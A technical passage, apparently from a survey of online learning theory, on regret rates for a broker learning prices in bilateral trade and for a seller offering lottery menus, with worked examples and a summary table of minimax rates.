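1. For $T_0$ rounds, it posts prices drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For every grid price $q$, it estimates $F(q)$ by the fraction of rounds in which the posted price was at least $q$ and the buyer accepted it, and $G(q)$ by the fraction in which the price was at most $q$ and the seller accepted it.
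2. For the remaining rounds, it runs a standard bandit algorithm on $K$ grid prices. After posting $q$, it reports a reward of $F(q)$ if the seller accepted plus $G(q)$ if the buyer accepted, using the estimates from the first step.

For example, if both valuations are uniform, $F(1/2)$ and $G(1/2)$ are both 1/8. The reported reward at 1/2 is 1/4 when both sides accept, 1/8 when one does and 0 when neither does. Its average is 1/8, which equals the expected gain from trade at that price, although the reported reward and the actual gain can differ considerably in a given round.

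The scouting rounds are expensive, but each one improves the estimates for all grid prices together. A more obvious method would estimate the acceptance probabilities at each grid price in turn, and its regret would be of order $T^{3/4}$. For Scouting Bandits, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove regret of at most

$$T_0+\Big(\frac{4M}{K+1}+\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{T_0}}\Big)(T-T_0)+\text{the bandit algorithm's regret}.$$

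With $T_0=T^{2/3}$ and $K=T^{1/3}$, every term is of order $T^{2/3}$ for fixed $M$. Over a million rounds, the broker scouts for 10,000 rounds and then chooses among 100 prices. Errors in $F$ and $G$ add at most about 25,000 to the regret, and the grid adds at most about $39{,}000\,M$. A broker who knows $M$ can use a finer grid and reduce the dependence on $M$ to $M^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

The rate can't improve further, because in the four-group instance only poor prices are informative. The method also depends on independence. Of the prices 3/8 and 5/8, one has an expected gain of 1/3 and the other 1/4, and which one is better depends on whether the density is $f$ or $g$. The factored formula gives 1/3 for both prices under both densities.

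### Two prices in the same round

A broker who may post one price to the seller and a higher one to the buyer can estimate the integrals directly, whatever the correlation between the valuations. Scouting Blindits, also by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, does this for each grid price $q$ in turn:

- In half of the test rounds, it offers the seller $q$ and asks the buyer for a random price between $q$ and 1. It records $1-q$ if they trade and 0 otherwise, which averages to the buyer's part of the gain.
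- In the other half, it offers the seller a random price between 0 and $q$ and asks the buyer for $q$. It records $q$ if they trade and 0 otherwise, which averages to the seller's part.

It then posts the grid price with the highest estimated total for the rest of the game and ignores all further feedback, hence the name.

At $q=3/8$, the seller's part is 1/8 under both densities, but the buyer's part is 5/24 under $f$ and 1/8 under $g$. In the test rounds for the buyer's part, a trade therefore happens with probability 1/3 under $f$ and 1/5 under $g$. A few hundred of these rounds are enough to tell $f$ from $g$ reliably.

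The algorithm only needs to observe whether a trade happened in each round, which is one bit of feedback. With a single price, one-bit feedback leads to linear regret even when valuations are independent and have bounded densities, so the second price matters more here than a second bit of feedback.

Testing one grid price reveals little about the others, and each test loses a constant amount of reward on average. With $K=T^{1/4}$ grid prices and about $\tfrac12\sqrt T\log T$ rounds for each of the two kinds of test, the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, the algorithm spends 442,000 rounds, or 44%, testing 32 prices. The $T^{3/4}$ lower bound from multi-apple tasting shows that no broker can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Bounded densities are also still necessary, because without them the needle lower bound applies even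 to a broker who posts two prices, if the broker may never subsidize a trade.

### Smoothed adversaries

Scouting Blindits assumes iid valuations because it commits to one price after its tests. The smoothed adversary of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues can instead choose a new distribution of valuation pairs in every round, based on everything that has happened so far. The only restriction is that each distribution must be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that its density with respect to the uniform distribution is at most $1/\sigma$.

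This rules out the nested-interval sequence, in which the adversary keeps placing valuations in intervals that shrink to a third of their width each round. With $\sigma=0.1$, for example, the seller's value falls in a given interval of length 0.01 with probability at most 0.1.

A broker who posts one price and receives partial feedback has linear regret, even if the two valuations in each round are independent. With full feedback, the broker can keep regret to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ by running Hedge (Multiplicative Weights) directly on the continuum of prices. With two prices and one-bit feedback, Blind-Exp3 still achieves regret of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, without assuming iid valuations.

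### Accepting half of the optimum

Another option is to leave the adversary unrestricted and aim only for sublinear 2-regret. With full feedback, Azar and colleagues obtain 2-regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, by competing with the best price on a grid. With partial feedback, they let the broker post two prices, as in Scouting Blindits, and obtain order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$. The second price is necessary because a broker with one price and two-bit feedback can't guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum.

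### Balancing the budget over the whole game

Global budget balance requires only that the broker's total profit is not negative, so the broker can spend earlier profits on subsidies. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance*, showed that this is enough for sublinear regret against an unrestricted oblivious adversary.

With a tiny subsidy, a broker who knows how the adversary builds the nested intervals, but not its coin flips, can trade in every round. In round $t$, the pair is either $(0,b)$ or $(s,1)$, and no single price trades with both. Offering the seller $s$ and asking the buyer for $b$ trades with either pair and requires a subsidy of $s-b$. If the first hidden interval has width 0.09, the subsidy is $0.09/3^t$ in round $t$ and totals less than 0.045 over the whole game.

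The broker can raise this money at the start. It offers the seller 0 and asks the buyer for 0.4 until the first left pair arrives and trades, earning the broker a profit of 0.4. Until then it misses one right pair on average, worth about 1/2, and afterwards it never misses a trade. Its total expected regret is about 1/2, compared with at least about $T/4$ for a broker that is not allowed to subsidize trades.

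A general algorithm has no access to the sequence in advance, so it uses a grid with $K$ cells. For each cell, it can offer the seller the upper end and ask the buyer for the lower end. If the best price $p^*$ lies in the cell, this pair of prices makes every trade that $p^*$ makes. It may also make trades in which the seller values the good more than the buyer does, but each of these loses at most $1/K$ because both values lie in the cell. The pair's total gain from trade is therefore at least that of $p^*$ minus $T/K$, and the subsidies total at most $T/K$.

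### Raising the money without much regret

The algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues first maximizes profit until it has saved enough for the subsidies, then maximizes gain from trade over the subsidized pairs.

The first phase has small regret, even though the prices that bring the most profit can lose many trades. This is because whenever the best price earns a large gain from trade, some pair of prices would also have earned a substantial profit. The trades at a price $p$ fall into bands by the buyer's surplus $b-p$, where band $i$ runs from $2^{-i}$ to $2^{-i+1}$. A broker who offers the seller $p$ and asks the buyer for $p+2^{-i}$ turns at least half of the surplus in band $i$ into profit. Only about $\log_2 T$ bands matter, so one of them holds at least about a $1/\log_2 T$ share of the buyers' surplus. The same argument applies to the sellers' surplus.

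A learning algorithm that runs on such pairs, with one pair for each band and each grid price, therefore either reaches its savings target or plays in a period when even the best price earns little. With full feedback, $K=\sqrt T$ cells and savings of $\sqrt T$, the total regret is at most

$$92\,\log^{3/2}(T)\,\sqrt T$$

against any oblivious adversary. Over a million rounds, this bound is more than four million and says nothing, so its value lies in the rate.

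With one-bit feedback, the algorithm uses $K=T^{1/4}$ cells and divides the game into $\sqrt T$ blocks. In each block, it tests each cell in one randomly chosen round and plays its current strategy in the others. A million rounds would be split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, with 32 tests per block. The tests again randomize one of the two prices, and their estimates have an error of at most $2/K$ on average. The regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithms, which Chen and colleagues proved is optimal, even for iid valuations. Subsidies remove the needle and the nested intervals without any assumption on densities, but the broker still has to test every cell separately.

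Under global budget balance, a fixed price is no longer the strongest natural benchmark. Bernasconi and colleagues also consider the best fixed distribution over price pairs that balances the budget on average, which may mix profitable and subsidized prices. They prove that this distribution can earn up to twice as much as the best fixed price but never more, so their algorithms have sublinear 2-regret against it. No algorithm can have sublinear $\alpha$-regret against it if $\alpha$ is too close to 1.

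### Reusing tests when valuations are independent

If the seller's and buyer's valuations are independent of each other and iid across rounds, a broker under global budget balance can achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$ without assuming a bounded density. With two-bit feedback, Scouting Bandits works almost unchanged once the first phase has raised the money for the subsidies. One-bit feedback is harder because the broker no longer sees each side's answer separately.

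Chen and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called fractal elimination. Estimating the buyer's part of the gain separately at every candidate price $p$, by offering the seller $p$ and the buyer random higher prices, leads back to $T^{3/4}$. The algorithm instead makes this estimate at a slightly higher price $\tau$ and converts it to one for $p$. Because the valuations are independent, the conversion only requires knowing how much less often a seller accepts $p$ than $\tau$. To measure this, the broker offers the seller $p$ in some rounds and $\tau$ in others, always offers the buyer the same low price $\sigma$, and takes the ratio of the two trade frequencies. The buyer's acceptance probability cancels in this ratio.

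For example, let both valuations be uniform, with $\tau=0.6$, $p=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.4$. Trades happen in 36% of rounds when the seller's price is $\tau$ and in 30% when it is $p$. The ratio is 5/6 because a seller accepts 0.5 with probability 0.5 and 0.6 with probability 0.6. The broker separately measures the small remaining part, which comes from buyers' prices between $p$ and $\tau$.

In these comparisons the seller's price is higher than the buyer's, so they require a subsidy. In each stage, the algorithm drops the candidates that are clearly worse than the best one and divides the rest into shorter segments. The prices it compares therefore get closer to good prices, and each comparison loses less reward as the algorithm needs more comparisons.

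### Allowing a deficit

A broker might be willing to lose some money overall in exchange for more trades. Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025), in *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation*, determine how much this helps. For every $\beta$ from 3/4 to 6/7, an algorithm with one-bit feedback can keep its deficit to order $T^\beta$ and its regret to order

$$T^{1-\beta/3},$$

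up to logarithms, against any oblivious adversary. Their matching lower bound holds even for iid valuations and two-bit feedback.

A rough count of cells gives the exponent. Testing $K$ cells at a constant loss per test leads to regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, as in multi-apple tasting. If the cells have width $1/K$, the subsidies needed can be as large as $T/K$. Setting $T/K=T^\beta$ gives $K=T^{1-\beta}$, so the regret exponent is $1-\beta/3$.

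Wide cells also permit trades that reduce welfare, and on a uniform grid the total loss could reach $T/K$, which is too much. Lunghi and colleagues avoid this with an adaptive grid, which starts with wide cells and splits a cell in two when the algorithm finds too many harmful trades there. Trades in a cell reduce welfare only when the seller's value is above the buyer's and both lie inside the cell. Since cells don't overlap, only a few can contain such pairs often. At $\beta=6/7$, the number of cells that need splitting reaches the order of $K$, and starting with wider cells no longer reduces the number of tests.

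Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret stays at about 32,000 for any deficit up to about 32,000. It falls to 25,000 with a deficit of 63,000 and to 19,000 with a deficit of 139,000, and larger deficits don't lower it further. As the deficit rises from 32,000 to 139,000, the broker pays almost nine units for each unit of gain from trade it recovers. Lunghi and colleagues argue that the deficit per round is negligible in the long run, but at $\beta=6/7$ it shrinks very slowly, from about 0.14 over a million rounds to about 0.02 over a trillion.

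### The rates for bilateral trade

The table gives the minimax regret up to logarithmic factors. "No subsidy" means the seller's price may not exceed the buyer's in any round, and "partial" feedback means one or two bits.

| Valuations | Feedback | Budget rule | Rate | Limiting obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iid | full | one price | $\sqrt T$ | prices that are nearly tied |
| iid, independent, bounded density | two-bit | one price | $T^{2/3}$ | only poor prices are informative |
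| iid, independent, bounded density | one-bit | one price | $T$ | environments with the same feedback |
| iid, independent | partial | no subsidy | $T$ | needle price |
| iid, bounded density | partial | one price | $T$ | environments with the same feedback |
| iid, bounded density | partial | two prices, no subsidy | $T^{3/4}$ | a costly test for every cell |
| smoothed adversary | full | one price | $\sqrt T$ | prices that are nearly tied |
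| smoothed adversary | partial | two prices, no subsidy | $T^{3/4}$ | a costly test for every cell |
| any sequence | full | no subsidy | $T$ | nested intervals |
| any sequence | full | global budget balance | $\sqrt T$ | prices that are nearly tied |
| iid, independent | partial | global budget balance | $T^{2/3}$ | only poor prices are informative |
| iid or any sequence | partial | global budget balance | $T^{3/4}$ | a costly test for every cell |
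| iid or any sequence | partial | deficit up to $T^\beta$, $\frac34\le\beta\le\frac67$ | $T^{1-\beta/3}$ | a costly test for every cell |

### Two observations from one buyer

In bilateral trade, a broker who posts two different prices to learn gives up trades, but a seller facing a single buyer can get a second observation without any loss. A seller who posts one price per buyer has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, because a small bump in revenue over a narrow range of prices can be hard to find. Zuo reduces this regret to about $\sqrt T$ by having the seller offer each buyer a menu.

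The seller picks two prices $p^-\le p^+$ and offers the buyer a lottery or a sure purchase. The lottery gives a half chance of getting the good and costs $p^-/2$ on average, while the sure purchase costs $(p^-+p^+)/2$. The buyer can also decline both. With prices of 0.4 and 0.7, the lottery costs 0.2 on average and the sure purchase costs 0.55.

| Buyer's value | Net value of the lottery | Net value of the sure purchase | Buyer's choice | Revenue |
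|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.25 | neither | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | lottery | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 | sure purchase | 0.55 |

The buyer's choice shows whether they would have accepted both prices, only the lower one, or neither. The revenue always equals the average of what the two posted prices would have earned, so the seller loses nothing by testing both.

A seller learns much more from two answers by the same buyer than from two answers by different buyers. In the pricing instance with a hidden bump between 0.80 and 0.81, about 0.39% of buyers have values in that cell in the baseline, and the bump moves all of them to 0.81. If the seller posts 0.81, the bump raises the acceptance rate only from 30.86% to 31.25%, and after 14,000 buyers the random variation is still as large as that difference. A menu built from 0.80 and 0.81 shows how each buyer would answer both prices.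 One buyer in 259 picks the menu's lottery in the baseline and nobody does if the bump is there, so about a thousand buyers are enough to detect the bump.

Zuo's algorithm draws the two prices so that each one, taken alone, has the distribution the learner intends to play, and so that they are more likely to be close together than far apart. The learner uses the two answers to find how much the loss changes between the two prices. It then estimates the loss at every price by adding up these changes along the line, giving more weight to those it rarely observes. The variance of these estimates grows only with the square of a logarithm, whereas the variance of ordinary bandit estimates can grow in proportion to the number of prices.

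The benchmark doesn't change either, since no fixed menu can beat the best fixed price. Any menu is equivalent to a mixture of posted prices, and a mixture earns no more than the best price in it. In bilateral trade under global budget balance, by contrast, a mixture of price pairs can beat every fixed price.

The result holds for any sequence of buyers' values that an oblivious adversary fixes in advance. It requires each buyer to be risk-neutral and to care only about the current round. A buyer who dislikes lotteries might choose differently and mislead the seller. The guarantee is of order $\sqrt T\log^{3/2}T$, which, ignoring constants, falls below $T^{2/3}$ only after more than $10^{13}$ rounds.
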